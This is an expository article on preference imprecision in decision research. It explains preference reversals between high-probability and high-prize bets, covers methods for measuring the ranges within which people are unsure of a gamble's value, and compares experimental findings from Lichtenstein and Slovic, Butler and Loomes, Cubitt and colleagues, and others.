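# Preference imprecision: stable preferences surrounded by a range of uncertainty

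## What does it mean for a preference to be imprecise?

A person's preference is imprecise when they know roughly, but not exactly, what an option is worth to them. When choosing between the option and a sum of money, they answer confidently if the sum is very small or very large and hesitate somewhere in between. Economists and psychologists have measured this hesitation since the 1980s, mostly with simple gambles for money. Their interest extends beyond gambles because many environmental improvements and safety measures have no market price, so some government bodies use surveys to find out how much the public values them. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, point out that such answers may shape policies on people's risks of death and injury, so it matters how exact the answers are.

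### A choice and a price that disagree

In this research, a gamble is a list of money prizes with the chance of each, such as a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17. Its certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person treats as exactly as good as the gamble. Its probability equivalent is the chance of winning a fixed, larger prize that the person treats as exactly as good. Asking for either equivalent is an elicitation procedure, and so is having people choose between two gambles, rate each for attractiveness, or name a price for buying or selling each. Standard economic theory assumes procedure invariance, which means that every elicitation procedure reveals the same ranking. Someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should choose A when offered both and put the higher price on A. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, uses this assumption to distinguish theories of rational choice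 from other theories of decision.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of gambles on which they expected the assumption to fail. Each pair contained a P-bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, with a low chance of a large one. In one pair, the P-bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the $-bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. They had 173 students choose from such pairs and, about an hour later, name the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. In every pair where they had chosen the P-bet, 127 of the students set a higher price on the $-bet.

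A standard reversal is choosing the P-bet but valuing the $-bet more highly, and a counter-reversal is the opposite. In Braga's tabulation of the experiment, standard reversals made up 42.5% of all choices and counter-reversals 3.1%. Those gambles were imaginary, but standard reversals were still much more common when Lichtenstein and Slovic let 14 students play for cash, at 32.1% against 4.8%. In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding as it applied to economics but, as Braga recounts, confirmed it instead.

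### Fixed values and constructed values

One response is to keep the assumption that people have definite values and attribute inconsistent answers to measurement error. On this fixed-value view, a gamble has a single value for a given person, and each answer measures that value with some error, much as a bathroom scale gives slightly different readings of the same weight. Some inconsistency is then harmless. Braga, who allows for some randomness in decisions, argues that only the lopsidedness of reversals challenges rational choice, since randomness alone should produce reversals of both kinds. Defenders of the fixed-value view can reply that error need not be symmetric, because each elicitation procedure may affect it differently. Collins and James (2015) take a position of this sort in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, which combines a model of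 probabilistic choice with the effect of the form in which people must give their answer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a different conclusion. They proposed that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, whereas people choosing between gambles have no natural starting point. In a further experiment with 49 pairs, differences in the amount to lose correlated with people's choices (0.82) but had no comparable effect on their prices, while the ratio of the two prizes correlated with prices (0.55) but hardly at all with choices (−0.03). It is hard to see how one stored value could produce both sets of answers. On the constructed-value view, there need not be one, because people assemble a response when asked. Different tasks may call on different mental processes with different biases, as Li and Loomes (2022) describe the view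 in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. The view's main strength is that Lichtenstein and Slovic used it to predict the reversal before they observed it. In its strongest form, though, it sets no limit on how far a change of procedure could move an answer. There are clearly limits, since hardly anyone would pay $10 for a gamble whose best prize is $4.

### The imprecision range

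The imprecision view treats such limits as part of the preference itself. For any good, a person has a lower value, below which they are sure the good is worth more than the money, and an upper value, above which they are sure it is worth less. The imprecision range is the set of values between these two, where they are not sure which they prefer. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) apply this definition by offering three possible answers for each sum of money: sure I prefer the object, sure I prefer the money, or not sure.

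Marta, an invented person, is offered a gamble with an even chance of £50 or nothing. She is sure she would rather play than take any sum below £20, and sure she would rather take any sum above £28 than play. When she works down a list of choices between the gamble and rising sums of money, she switches to the money at £22. When a researcher asks for her lowest selling price, she says £27. On the fixed-value view, at least one of these numbers contains an error. On the constructed-value view, each procedure led Marta to construct a different value. On the imprecision view, both numbers are consistent with what she is sure of, because they lie between £20 and £28. A selling price of £33 would contradict what she is sure of, because she would be refusing £30 for the gamble when she is sure she would rather have the £30.

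Marta's imprecision range runs from a lower limit L = £20 to an upper limit U = £28, and any answer c with L ≤ c ≤ U is consistent with the comparisons she is sure of. Her core preference consists of the comparisons outside this range, which she makes with confidence and which should not depend on how the question is asked. The permissible range is wider, from £0 to £50 for this gamble, and includes every answer that would not make her prefer a plainly worse option. The rival views are extreme cases. If L equals U, Marta has a fixed value. If the imprecision range fills the permissible range, her core preference is only to refuse obviously bad deals, and the elicitation procedure can move her answer almost anywhere in that range.

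Marta's ranking of two gambles can differ between procedures only if their ranges overlap, assuming her sure preferences are transitive. If the lower limit of gamble A is above the upper limit of gamble B, some sum of money falls between them. She is sure that she prefers A to that sum and that sum to B, so she must rank A first under every procedure. Now suppose her range for a second, riskier gamble runs from £18 to £45 and overlaps her range for the first. She may price the first gamble at £24 and the second at £35 and still choose the first, provided that she is also unsure in the direct choice. The overlap permits this standard reversal but does not predict it, so it does not explain why prices so often favour the $-bet and choices the P-bet.

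Three claims make up this account, and any of them could turn out to be false.

*The range is a real feature of people's preferences, and researchers can measure it.* Cubitt and colleagues analysed the answers of 79 participants and found that, averaged over the gambles, 87% reported a range. As they acknowledge, a sceptic could say that the question itself produced these ranges. Nobody rewards participants for reporting doubt accurately, and someone who guesses the purpose of the experiment might report a small range around a value that is actually exact. The claim that the ranges are real would fail if their widths had no sensible relation to the gambles or to anything else people do.

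*Elicitation procedures move answers only within the range.* This claim risks being circular, because anyone can reconcile two prices by supposing a range wide enough to hold both. A researcher therefore has to measure the range separately from the prices it should explain. That measurement is itself an elicitation procedure, so the claim would be in doubt if the limits shifted a good deal with the wording, or with whether the sums ran upward or downward. One old result already counts somewhat against it. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked their students to mark on a four-point scale how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. For choices of the P-bet, the average was 3.10 when the prices later reversed the choice and 3.06 when they agreed with it. If reversals came only from comparisons about which people were unsure, we would expect the reversed preferences to be weaker. However, strength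 is not the same as sureness, and the students had no way to answer "not sure".

*Comparisons outside the range are stable.* If Marta is sure today that she prefers the gamble to £15, she should still prefer it next week, whether she is choosing or pricing. If she often changed her mind about answers she was sure of, they would be no better a guide to her preferences than her answers inside the range. When Cubitt and colleagues asked the same people about fourteen gambles twice, the average range showed no systematic change in position or width. This is encouraging, but individuals' limits could have moved in opposite directions without changing the average, and both measurements came from a single session of about ninety minutes.

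### Where the idea came from

MacCrimmon and Smith set out the model in *Imprecise equivalences*, an unpublished 1986 working paper at the University of British Columbia. Butler and Loomes explain it with a gamble that offers an 80% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing. The task is to find an equally good alternative using other chances of $40, $20 and nothing. An 80% chance of $40 and otherwise $20 is plainly better than the original gamble, and an 80% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing is plainly worse. These two alternatives mark the ends of the permissible range.

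A conventional model requires that a person comparing a gamble with a range of alternatives can name the single alternative that is exactly as good. MacCrimmon and Smith allowed that she might rule out part of the range and then get stuck. In Butler and Loomes's illustration, each alternative pays either $40 or $20. She is confident that she prefers the alternative when its chance of paying $40 is above 60%, confident that she prefers the gamble when that chance is below 10%, and unsure in between. If the experimenter insists on an answer, she will pick a point between those figures, and on another occasion she might pick any other point between them. Butler and Loomes describe this model of imprecision as "quite loosely specified". It does not specify where in the range an answer will fall, so predicting the direction of a bias requires an added assumption about that.

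A year later, Cohen, Jaffray and Said (1987), in *Experimental comparison of individual behavior under risk and under uncertainty*, gave people lists in which each row offered a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. People could report indifference or uncertainty as well as a preference. Their answers therefore recorded imprecision ranges, though measuring these was not the aim of the study. According to Cubitt and colleagues, Cohen et al. combined the indifferent and uncertain rows, took the midpoint as the person's certainty equivalent, and analysed the midpoints.

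Butler and Loomes (1988) studied the difficulty of deciding in *Decision difficulty and imprecise preferences*. More than 100 participants, whose pay depended on their results, made a short series of choices close to the value of a gamble, then stated a certainty equivalent. They recorded how confident they felt at each step. Many did not find the task easy, and Butler and Loomes describe a "sphere of haziness" in which people often have to decide. About two decades later, they applied MacCrimmon and Smith's model to preference reversals and then to other departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

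### Other meanings of the word

Economists have not used "imprecision" consistently. In *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, Bayrak and Hey (2020) survey the terms used for it: vagueness, incompleteness, randomness, unsureness, indecisiveness and thick indifference curves. They observe that some of these are theoretical constructs and some are empirical. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence for another.

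People report unsureness by ticking "not sure", and they show randomness by answering the same question differently on two occasions. Either can occur without the other. Someone may feel sure on both Monday and Friday but give opposite answers, or may feel unsure every time but always settle on £24. Theorists have modelled randomness as errors in carrying out a fixed preference, and also as a fresh draw, at each decision, from a set of complete rankings. Neither model requires the person to feel any doubt. Cubitt and colleagues find that unsureness and randomness go together in their data, but they keep the concepts separate because noise might reflect errors in choosing, while imprecision reflects the difficulty of reaching a decision. Indecisiveness is close to unsureness, though the word describes delay and wavering in the act of deciding better than it describes the preference.

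Incompleteness is a claim about the structure of a person's preferences. Standard theory assumes that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference means judging the two exactly equally good, so any small improvement to one makes the person prefer it. Preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs, the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Those options are incomparable, and adding a pound to one may leave the person as undecided as before.

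Thick indifference curves are another way to describe this insensitivity to small improvements. An indifference curve joins all the options that a person judges equally good, and it is normally a thin line because a small improvement moves the person off it. A theorist who thickens the line into a band can say that Marta is indifferent between the gamble and £22, and also between the gamble and £27. This is an odd kind of equality, since both amounts equal the gamble but Marta certainly prefers £27 to £22.

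The limits themselves can also be vague. Marta gave £20 and £28 as the points where her confidence begins, but she may find it as hard to justify £20 rather than £19.50 as she did to name a single price for the gamble. Her range shows where she reported being unsure, but we can't tell from its width alone whether the underlying preference is incomplete, thickly indifferent, or definite but hard for her to find.

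## How is the width of an imprecision range measured?

Measuring an imprecision range means finding its two limits. Most researchers ask people directly where these are. Others look for sums at which people answer the same question differently on different occasions, or ask people how confident they are in a price they have just given. These methods give quite different results, both for the width of the range and for the share of people who have one.

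### The response table

Cubitt and colleagues gave participants a table to fill in for each gamble. For a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, the first column listed 37 guaranteed sums, from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. Three more columns were for the possible answers. Participants first drew one vertical line through the rows where they were sure they preferred the gamble and another through the rows where they were sure they preferred the money. If any rows remained, they drew a third line through those in the "not sure" column.

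Cubitt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant who is sure of preferring the gamble to every sum up to £23, and sure of preferring the money from £27 upwards. The "not sure" rows run from £23.50 to £26.50, so the imprecision range is £3 wide. Because the sums rise in 50p steps, each limit could lie between two neighbouring rows, and the actual width could be from £3 to £4. The permissible range for this gamble, from its worst prize to its best, is £18 wide.

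The participant also draws a horizontal line at the point where they would switch from the gamble to the money. In the example this falls between £24 and £24.50, which gives a certainty equivalent of £24. At the end of the session, one random draw picks a table and another picks a row, and the participant receives whatever they chose in that row. Their answers cannot affect which row comes up, so nobody gains by choosing the option they like less. This payment procedure is a variant of a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. It gives participants an incentive to report their switch point truthfully, but not their range. Someone who marks every row from £19 to £33 as "not sure" earns the same as someone who reports no doubt, if both switch at £24.

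A researcher who has both a range and a switch point can see where in the range the answer falls. In this example, the answer is 50p above the lower limit and £2.50 below the upper one. Cohen et al. used midpoints, so they would have recorded a certainty equivalent of £25 instead of the £24 this participant chose.

To read a range from the table, researchers must assume that a person's unsure rows form one unbroken block, that "sure" means the same in every row, and that seeing the whole list does not affect the answers. The last assumption is doubtful. Butler and Loomes cite a 2007 experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which people ranked the same two gambles among different sets of other gambles. The certainty equivalents inferred from these rankings were about 50% higher when most of the other gambles were less attractive. A response table contains no other gambles, but it begins and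 ends with the worst and best prizes, and participants with little idea of their own preference could mark a few rows near the middle. But the full list also makes mistakes easy to correct, and Cubitt and colleagues wanted participants to be able to revise the range, for instance if choosing a switch point had settled some of their doubts.

### One comparison at a time

Butler and Loomes instead showed participants one pair of options at a time on a computer screen. In one version, option A always offered a 60% chance of $60 (Australian dollars) and otherwise nothing. Option B began plainly better, with the same 60% chance of $60 but otherwise $20. Participants could answer that they definitely preferred A, probably preferred A, probably preferred B or definitely preferred B. After each answer, the program made B slightly worse by moving two percentage points of probability from the $60 prize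 to the $20 prize. Once B offered $20 for certain, the program moved probability from $20 to nothing, until B was a 60% chance of $20 and plainly worse than A.

Participants typically started with "definitely B", then moved to "probably B", "probably A" and finally "definitely A". The switch from "probably B" to "probably A" marks the point where the two options are equally good. The switches from "definitely B" to "probably B" and from "probably A" to "definitely A" mark the limits of the range. Forty-four people took part in this version. On average, they stopped definitely preferring B when it offered about a 15% chance of $60 and otherwise $20. They started definitely preferring A when B offered about a 90% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing. These limits were 25 percentage points apart, out of a permissible range of 100.

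With four answers, researchers do not need a separate question about the switch point, but people with no leaning have to invent one. Cubitt and colleagues considered a single "not sure" answer simpler and more direct. Neither format ensures that two people mean the same thing by "sure" or "definitely". Butler and Loomes assume only that each person applies the same standard from one gamble to the next.

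The direction of the sequence is a more serious problem. Half of the participants started with B at its worst and saw it improve. Butler and Loomes found that when people valued a P-bet in money by this method, the upper limit lay roughly 60% to 80% of the way up the permissible range, depending on the direction. The imprecision range covered about 24% of the permissible range, so the limit could shift by nearly the width of the range it was meant to mark. This counts against the claim that comparisons outside the range do not depend on how the question is asked. Perhaps people keep giving the same answer until something makes them reconsider. Butler and Loomes assigned the direction at random, which balances the two directions in the average but can't show where a particular person's limits actually are.

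Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes had used a similar method in 1994 to ask people about the risk of non-fatal road injuries. *Preference Cloud Theory* (Bayrak, 2016), a doctoral thesis in economics, describes their device, a numbered disc with a small window that showed one sum of money at a time. Respondents said whether they were definitely willing to pay that sum, definitely unwilling, or unsure. The interviewer turned the disc to a higher sum if they were willing and to a lower one if they were unwilling. If there was a gap between the most a respondent would definitely pay and the least they would definitely refuse to pay, the interviewer asked for a best estimate.

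Respondents could not see the ends of the disc's scale, so they could not simply aim for the middle, although the first number they saw may still have influenced them. The response table recorded which of two things people preferred, but the disc recorded whether they would trade at a price, so a reluctance to trade could look like doubt about value. Payment ladders, used in surveys on public goods, are a paper version of much the same questions.

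### Sliders

The instruments described so far sort confidence into three or four categories, but Butler and Loomes used a finer scale in their 1988 experiment. After each choice between a gamble and a sure sum, participants moved a cursor to one of 51 positions between "very confident" and "very unsure". This scale can show confidence falling gradually as the sum approaches the value of the gamble. But to turn the positions into a range, a researcher has to decide where on the scale doubt begins, and the width depends on that decision. In their later work, Butler and Loomes replaced the 51 positions with the four answers.

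The label on a slider also matters. People are sure that they prefer £10.01 to £10, but hardly anyone cares much about the difference, so this comparison would score close to zero on a slider for strength of preference. A researcher who read low scores as doubt would wrongly place it inside the imprecision range.

Bayrak also mentions a less direct sign of imprecision. In the 1988 experiment, participants could state the value of a gamble to the nearest penny, but most rounded it to the nearest 50p. This suggests that they did not know their values to the penny, although some may have rounded for convenience.

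### Why payment does not reward honest doubt

Experimental economists usually trust an answer more if a false one would cost the participant money. They can give participants a reason to choose honestly by handing over the chosen option, but they have no similar way to reward an honest report of doubt. A researcher can pay someone for a rain forecast according to the next day's weather, but no later event reveals whether Marta, the invented participant of the previous section, was really unsure between a gamble and £25. If the researcher attaches a consequence to the answer "not sure", that answer becomes a third option, which people may choose or avoid because of the consequence, whatever their doubts.

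The most obvious consequence is a coin flip between the two options. Suppose it applies to the £25 row of the table for the gamble on £35 and £17. Answering "not sure" now means choosing a new gamble, with a 50% chance of £25, a 30% chance of £35 and a 20% chance of £17. If u(£25) is the utility of the money and U(G) is the expected utility of the original gamble, the expected utility of the coin flip is

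½ u(£25) + ½ U(G).

The coin flip's expected utility is halfway between those of the two options, so it is always lower than that of the better one unless they are exactly equal. Someone who follows expected utility theory and leans even slightly towards the gamble should therefore answer "sure", however hesitant they feel. Someone who likes to spread their bets may answer "not sure" without any doubt. The coin flip measures how much people like or dislike leaving a decision to chance, and Cubitt and colleagues rejected it for essentially this reason. Other experimenters deliberately pay for randomisation to separate imprecision from indifference.

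Butler and Loomes doubt that anyone could devise a payment for honest confidence that is simple enough not to create "additional uncertainty". They suggest checking instead whether people seem to have thought about their unpaid answers and whether those answers agree with choices made for real money. Their participants appear to pass the first test, since the points at which they changed their answers varied with the prizes and probabilities and did not simply come after a set number of steps. For the second test, participants made 43 choices, one of which the researchers selected at random and paid. These choices departed from expected utility theory in largely the same directions as the unpaid switch points. This is good evidence for the switch points but weaker evidence for the limits of the imprecision range, because a paid choice does not reveal how confident the person was.

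Cubitt and colleagues add that economists who study happiness also rely on unpaid reports. They think the lack of payment doesn't show whether such reports are valid, which has to be tested with evidence.

### The buyer-seller mechanism

Bayrak and Kriström (2016), in *Is there a valuation gap?*, nevertheless tried to make both limits of a range affect what people earn. Participants stated either a single value or a range for a good before they knew whether they would be buying or selling it. A random draw then assigned each role with equal probability, and another set a market price. A buyer bought the good if the price was inside or below their stated range. A seller sold it if the price was inside or above their range. For a stated range from L to U and a market price p, the rules are

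buy if p ≤ U, and sell if p ≥ L.

Bayrak explains the incentives with the example of a person whose true range is $5 to $10. If she reports $5 to $12, she may have to buy the good for $11, which is more than she is willing to pay. If she reports $3 to $10, she may have to sell it for $4. If she reports only $5 to $8, she misses a chance to buy at $9, and if she reports only $7 to $10, she misses a chance to sell at $6. Bayrak concludes that the person cannot do better than to report her true range.

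However, Bayrak's own analysis shows that she can do equally well by reporting any single value between $5 and $10 instead of the full range. Bayrak assumes that people are indifferent between the good and every sum inside their range, so buying at $9 or selling at $6 gains her nothing, and she loses nothing by missing these trades. The mechanism therefore gives people no incentive to reveal their doubt, though it does discourage them from exaggerating it.

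The assumption of indifference is a weakness. Someone who thinks a good is worth between $5 and $10 may not want to trade at every price in that range. She may prefer to buy only below $5 and sell only above $10, to avoid a trade she might regret. The rules do not allow this, because her upper limit would have to be below her lower one. Her safest answer may be a single figure in the middle, which would hide her imprecision completely. Bayrak and Kriström's data suggest that such caution is common. Some of their participants gave a single buying or selling price for a lottery ticket. The buying prices matched the lower limits that other participants reported, and the selling prices matched the upper limits. If people are this cautious, the mechanism probably understates the width of their ranges.

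### Repeated choices

Researchers can also measure the range from people's choices, without asking whether they are sure. People make the same choices several times, and the range consists of the sums of money at which their answers are inconsistent. Maksymov and Pogrebna (2023), in *The Physics of Preference*, applied this definition to data from experiments at the University of Warwick. Their main aim was to model human choices with equations from the physics of magnetism. In one experiment, 81 people chose between an 80% chance of £40 and sure sums from £16 to £36, and made each choice four times. A person with an imprecision range should always take the gamble when the sure sum is low, always take the money when it is high, and give mixed answers in between.

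This method lets a researcher pay people for their choices in the usual way. But it measures randomness, and people can be unsure without being inconsistent. Four repetitions are also too few to detect mild inconsistency reliably. If someone takes the gamble nine times out of ten at a certain sum, there is a chance of 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%, that all four of their answers agree and the sum wrongly appears to lie outside the range.

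Simple mistakes have the opposite effect. Someone with an exact value for a gamble might still pick the wrong option 2% of the time. Over 36 choices (nine sums, four times each), their chance of making at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. A researcher who treated any inconsistency as a sign of imprecision would wrongly attribute a range to about half of such people. Inconsistent answers are better evidence of imprecision when they cluster around the sum at which the person usually switches.

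### Confidence in a stated value

With the response table, researchers fix a level of confidence, "sure", and participants report how wide the range is. Researchers can instead fix the width and ask about confidence. For example, a participant who has valued a gamble at £24 might say how certain they are, from 0% to 100%, that its value to them lies within 50p of that figure. Such questions are meant to measure what the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call "cognitive uncertainty", a person's doubt about which decision is best for them. Such a question takes only a few seconds and can follow almost any numerical answer, so it suits long surveys better than a response table does.

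Converting confidence into a width requires further assumptions. Suppose someone is 33% certain that the value lies within 50p of £24, a band £1 wide. If they consider every value in their range equally likely, the range must be about £3 wide. If their doubt instead follows a bell curve centred on £24, they are 95% certain that the value lies within a range about £4.50 wide. Their answer also doesn't show whether they think £24 is more likely to be too high or too low, whereas a response table would.

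The question also assumes that people have an exact value, even if they find it hard to identify. If their preferences are incomplete, there may be no such value, and it is unclear what a confidence of 33% would mean. Payment doesn't help, because the researcher has no independent record of the value to check the answer against.

### How many people have a range?

| Source | What counts as having a range | Share of people |
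|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Reporting uncertainty in a list of choices | About 10% |
| Bayrak and Kriström | Stating a range before knowing whether one will buy or sell | 46% to 62% for three ordinary goods |
| Maksymov and Pogrebna | Giving inconsistent answers when choices recur | 73% to 98%, depending on the gamble |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Marking sums as "not sure" in a response table | 61% to 100%, depending on the gamble |

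Butler and Loomes do not give an exact share, but they report that only a few participants consistently switched directly from definitely preferring one option to definitely preferring the other. The figure for Cohen et al., which comes from Bayrak's review, is therefore the exception. Cohen et al. used lists similar to those of Cubitt and colleagues, so using a list cannot explain the difference.

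Two details of their design might explain the 10% figure. First, some people who could not decide may have answered "indifferent" instead of "uncertain", and Bayrak reports that participants misunderstood these answers. This explanation works only if the 10% excludes people who answered "indifferent". Second, when participants gave an undecided answer, the experimenter chose at random which option they received as payment. As with the coin flip above, anyone with a slight leaning had a reason to state a preference and hide their doubt. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require running the same lists with and without the "indifferent" answer and the random payment.

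Bayrak and Kriström's lower shares also fit this pattern, since their mechanism does not penalise people for hiding a range. However, they used different goods, including chocolate and soft drinks, and people may know better what these are worth to them. None of the percentages measures how wide the ranges are, because a person who is unsure about a single pound counts the same as one who is unsure about ten.

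### Money scales and probability scales

Cubitt and colleagues measured ranges in pounds, while Butler and Loomes measured many of theirs in percentage points of probability. Expressing each width as a share of its permissible range gives them a common unit, but that isn't enough to compare them. Butler and Loomes did this for the bets in their study of preference reversals, where the ranges were about 24% of the permissible range for certainty equivalents and about 28% for probability equivalents. The difference doesn't show that people were less precise about probabilities.

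The width of a range for a probability equivalent depends on the prize the researcher chooses. Suppose Marta is valuing an 80% chance of £10. If the fixed prize is £40, she might be unsure whether a chance of between 12% and 22% of winning it is as good as the gamble. The permissible range runs from 0% to 80%, because an 80% chance of £40 is plainly better than an 80% chance of £10. Her imprecision range therefore covers 12.5% of the permissible range. With a fixed prize of £100, a smaller chance is enough to match the gamble, and her range might be 5% to 9%. The permissible range is still 0% to 80%, so the share falls to 5%, although her opinion of the gamble has not changed.

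Converting percentage points into pounds would not solve the problem, because the researcher would have to know how much money each extra percentage point of a chance to win £40 is worth to Marta. That is another preference, and it may be imprecise too.

Even on a single probability scale, the points may not be equivalent. In Butler and Loomes's gamble on $60, the average range was 25 points wide. About 15 of those points exchanged a chance of $60 for a chance of $20, which changed the average payout by 40 cents a point. The other 10 exchanged a chance of $20 for a chance of nothing, which changed it by 20 cents a point. Butler and Loomes added the two together as if they were the same unit. Cubitt and colleagues are more cautious about their own widths, which they interpret as the imprecision of a gamble's value on a money scale, not as a property of the gamble itself.

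## Why do people choose one bet and put a higher price on the other?

When the imprecision ranges of two bets overlap, counter-reversals can occur as easily as standard reversals. Yet when people price the bets in money, standard reversals are far more common. An account based on imprecision therefore has to explain this asymmetry. Researchers disagree about whether it comes from the bets themselves, from randomness in people's choices, or from the task of naming a sum of money.

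### Equal errors cancel out

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether simple error could produce the pattern, and rejected the idea. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, sets out their model. A share p of people truly prefer the P-bet, and the rest truly prefer the $-bet. When choosing, people pick the bet they like less with probability r. When pricing, they put the higher price on the bet they like less with probability s. A standard reversal occurs when someone who prefers the P-bet makes a mistake only in pricing, or when someone who prefers the $-bet makes a mistake only in choosing. The probabilities are

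standard reversal: p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

counter-reversal: pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

If errors are equally common in both tasks, r equals s and both expressions reduce to r(1 − r). The two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, however often people make errors and whichever bet they prefer. If the error rates differ, standard reversals exceed counter-reversals by (2p − 1)(s − r). Noisier pricing therefore favours standard reversals when most people prefer the P-bet and counter-reversals when most prefer the $-bet.

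The model uses a single s for everyone, which is reasonable if the random error around each bet's value is the same size. Such an error would reverse prices equally often for people who prefer the P-bet and people who prefer the $-bet equally strongly. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had 184 people choose eight times between a $-bet (a 25% chance of £50) and a P-bet (an 80% chance of £12), and value each bet four times. Of the 144 who chose the P-bet more often, 117 gave the $-bet the higher median value. Of the 35 who chose the $-bet more often, only one gave the P-bet the higher value. If the usual choice shows which bet a person prefers, the error rate in pricing was 81% for people who preferred the P-bet and 3% for people who preferred the $-bet, and no single value of s can fit both rates.

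Errors of unequal size could explain this pattern better. Braga supposes that an inattentive person sometimes names a random sum between zero and the prize. If someone priced both a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32 (the $-bet) this way, the $-bet would get the higher price 87.5% of the time. This would happen because the $-bet has a wider range of possible prices, even though the person has no bias towards it. MacCrimmon and Smith proposed a similar explanation in 1986, but based it on imprecision rather than inattention.

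### More room above than below

In MacCrimmon and Smith's account, people who are unsure of a certainty equivalent can pick any value that is not obviously wrong, and the $-bet gives them more high values to pick from. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, tested this idea with a $-bet with a 25% chance of A$80 (A$20 on average) and a P-bet with a 70% chance of A$24 (A$16.80 on average). Both bets paid nothing otherwise.

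The permissible range is A$0 to A$80 for the $-bet but only A$0 to A$24 for the P-bet, because a sure A$25 is plainly better than a chance of A$24. Suppose Marta, the invented participant from earlier sections, thinks each bet is worth about A$15. She could underprice either bet by up to A$15, but she could overprice the P-bet by at most A$9 and the $-bet by as much as A$65. If her uncertainty extends further where there is more room, she is more likely to put the higher price on the $-bet, even if she would choose the P-bet.

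The extreme case, in which people know nothing about their values except the permissible ranges, gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. If every permissible answer is equally likely, the price of the $-bet will exceed A$24 in 70% of cases, and no price for the P-bet can match it. In the other 30%, each bet is equally likely to have the higher price. The $-bet therefore has the higher price with probability

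0.70 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.85.

Now suppose people state each bet's probability equivalent, the chance of winning A$160 that they consider as good as the bet. A 25% chance of A$160 is better than a 25% chance of A$80, so the permissible range for the $-bet runs only from 0% to 25%. For the P-bet it runs from 0% to 70%. If Marta thinks each bet is about as good as a 10% chance of A$160, she has 15 percentage points of room above her answer for the $-bet and 60 for the P-bet. If people answered at random within these ranges, the P-bet would have the higher probability equivalent about 82% of the time. So the same reasoning that predicts standard reversals with money predicts counter-reversals with probabilities.

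These predictions depend on two assumptions. The first is that a person's uncertainty extends further in the direction where there is more room. If the imprecision range for the $-bet were wide but centred on the same value as the range for the P-bet, it would produce more low prices as well as more high ones. The second is that nothing similar biases the direct choice, where people only have to pick a bet. MacCrimmon and Smith's model makes both assumptions plausible but doesn't guarantee either.

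The second prediction is also consistent with the constructed-value view. People who price a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting downward might start from its chance of winning when asked to answer with a probability. They would start at 70% for the P-bet and 25% for the $-bet, and adjusting too little would produce counter-reversals. But the imprecision account also predicts that people should report a wider range of uncertainty for the $-bet when they answer in money, and for the P-bet when they answer in probability.

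### Butler and Loomes's experiment

Butler and Loomes used their four answers to measure values and imprecision ranges as people compared each bet with an alternative that changed step by step. For certainty equivalents, the alternative was a sure sum. *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) describes a version in which this sum began at A$1 and rose by A$1 at a time. For probability equivalents, the alternative was a chance of winning A$160. People also chose directly between the two bets.

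Collins and James give the resulting reversal rates alongside those from their own experiment, in which 60 people considered the same two bets with the prizes halved and in US dollars. The fixed prize for probability equivalents was $80.

| Experiment | Form of the valuation | Standard reversals | Counter-reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | Sure sum of money | 50.2% | 0.75% |
| Butler and Loomes | Chance of winning A$160 | 5.2% | 18.0% |
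| Collins and James | Sure sum of money | 48.3% | 6.7% |
| Collins and James | Chance of winning $80 | 21.7% | 15.0% |

Butler and Loomes found both of the asymmetries that MacCrimmon and Smith's reasoning predicts, and believed they were the first to report the second. Consistent with that reasoning, people were unsure over a wider range for the $-bet when valuing the bets in money, and over a wider range for the P-bet when valuing them in probability. If each bet's range of uncertainty covered the average share of its permissible range, 24% in money and 28% in probability, the widths in money would be about A$19 for the $-bet and A$6 for the P-bet. In probability, they would be about 7 percentage points for the $-bet and 20 for the P-bet.

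Butler and Loomes did not pay people for reporting their doubts, but they also had them make some choices for real money. They offered each bet against five sure sums and five chances of winning A$160. As the sure sum rose, the share of people choosing the $-bet fell more slowly than the share choosing the P-bet. As the chance of A$160 rose, the share choosing the P-bet fell more slowly. We would expect a slower fall if people are less certain where their switch point lies, so the paid choices are consistent with the reported ranges. But each person made each of these choices only once, so a slower fall could also mean that people differ more from one another.

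The sizes of the asymmetries fit less well. Suppose again that people pick at random from the permissible range, and that a share c choose the P-bet. The rate of standard reversals in money should then be 0.85c, which matches the observed 50.2% if c is 59%. With that share, the rate of counter-reversals should be about 6%, eight times what Butler and Loomes found. In probability, if the same choices apply, the rates should be about 11% and 34%, roughly twice those observed. Nobody holds this extreme view, and narrower ranges would produce fewer reversals. But MacCrimmon and Smith's loosely specified model predicts only the direction of the asymmetry on each scale. Predicting its size requires further assumptions about the width and position of the ranges and where in them answers fall.

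Even the direction is less certain than Butler and Loomes's results suggest. Collins and James reproduced the money asymmetry, but in probability their 60 participants made slightly more standard reversals than counter-reversals (13 against 9). That difference is small, but Collins and James used five pairs of bets in this part of the experiment, all with a 70% and a 25% chance of winning, so the permissible ranges were the same throughout. Counter-reversals were clearly more common in only one pair, and across all five the rates were almost identical, at 15.7% and 16.0%.

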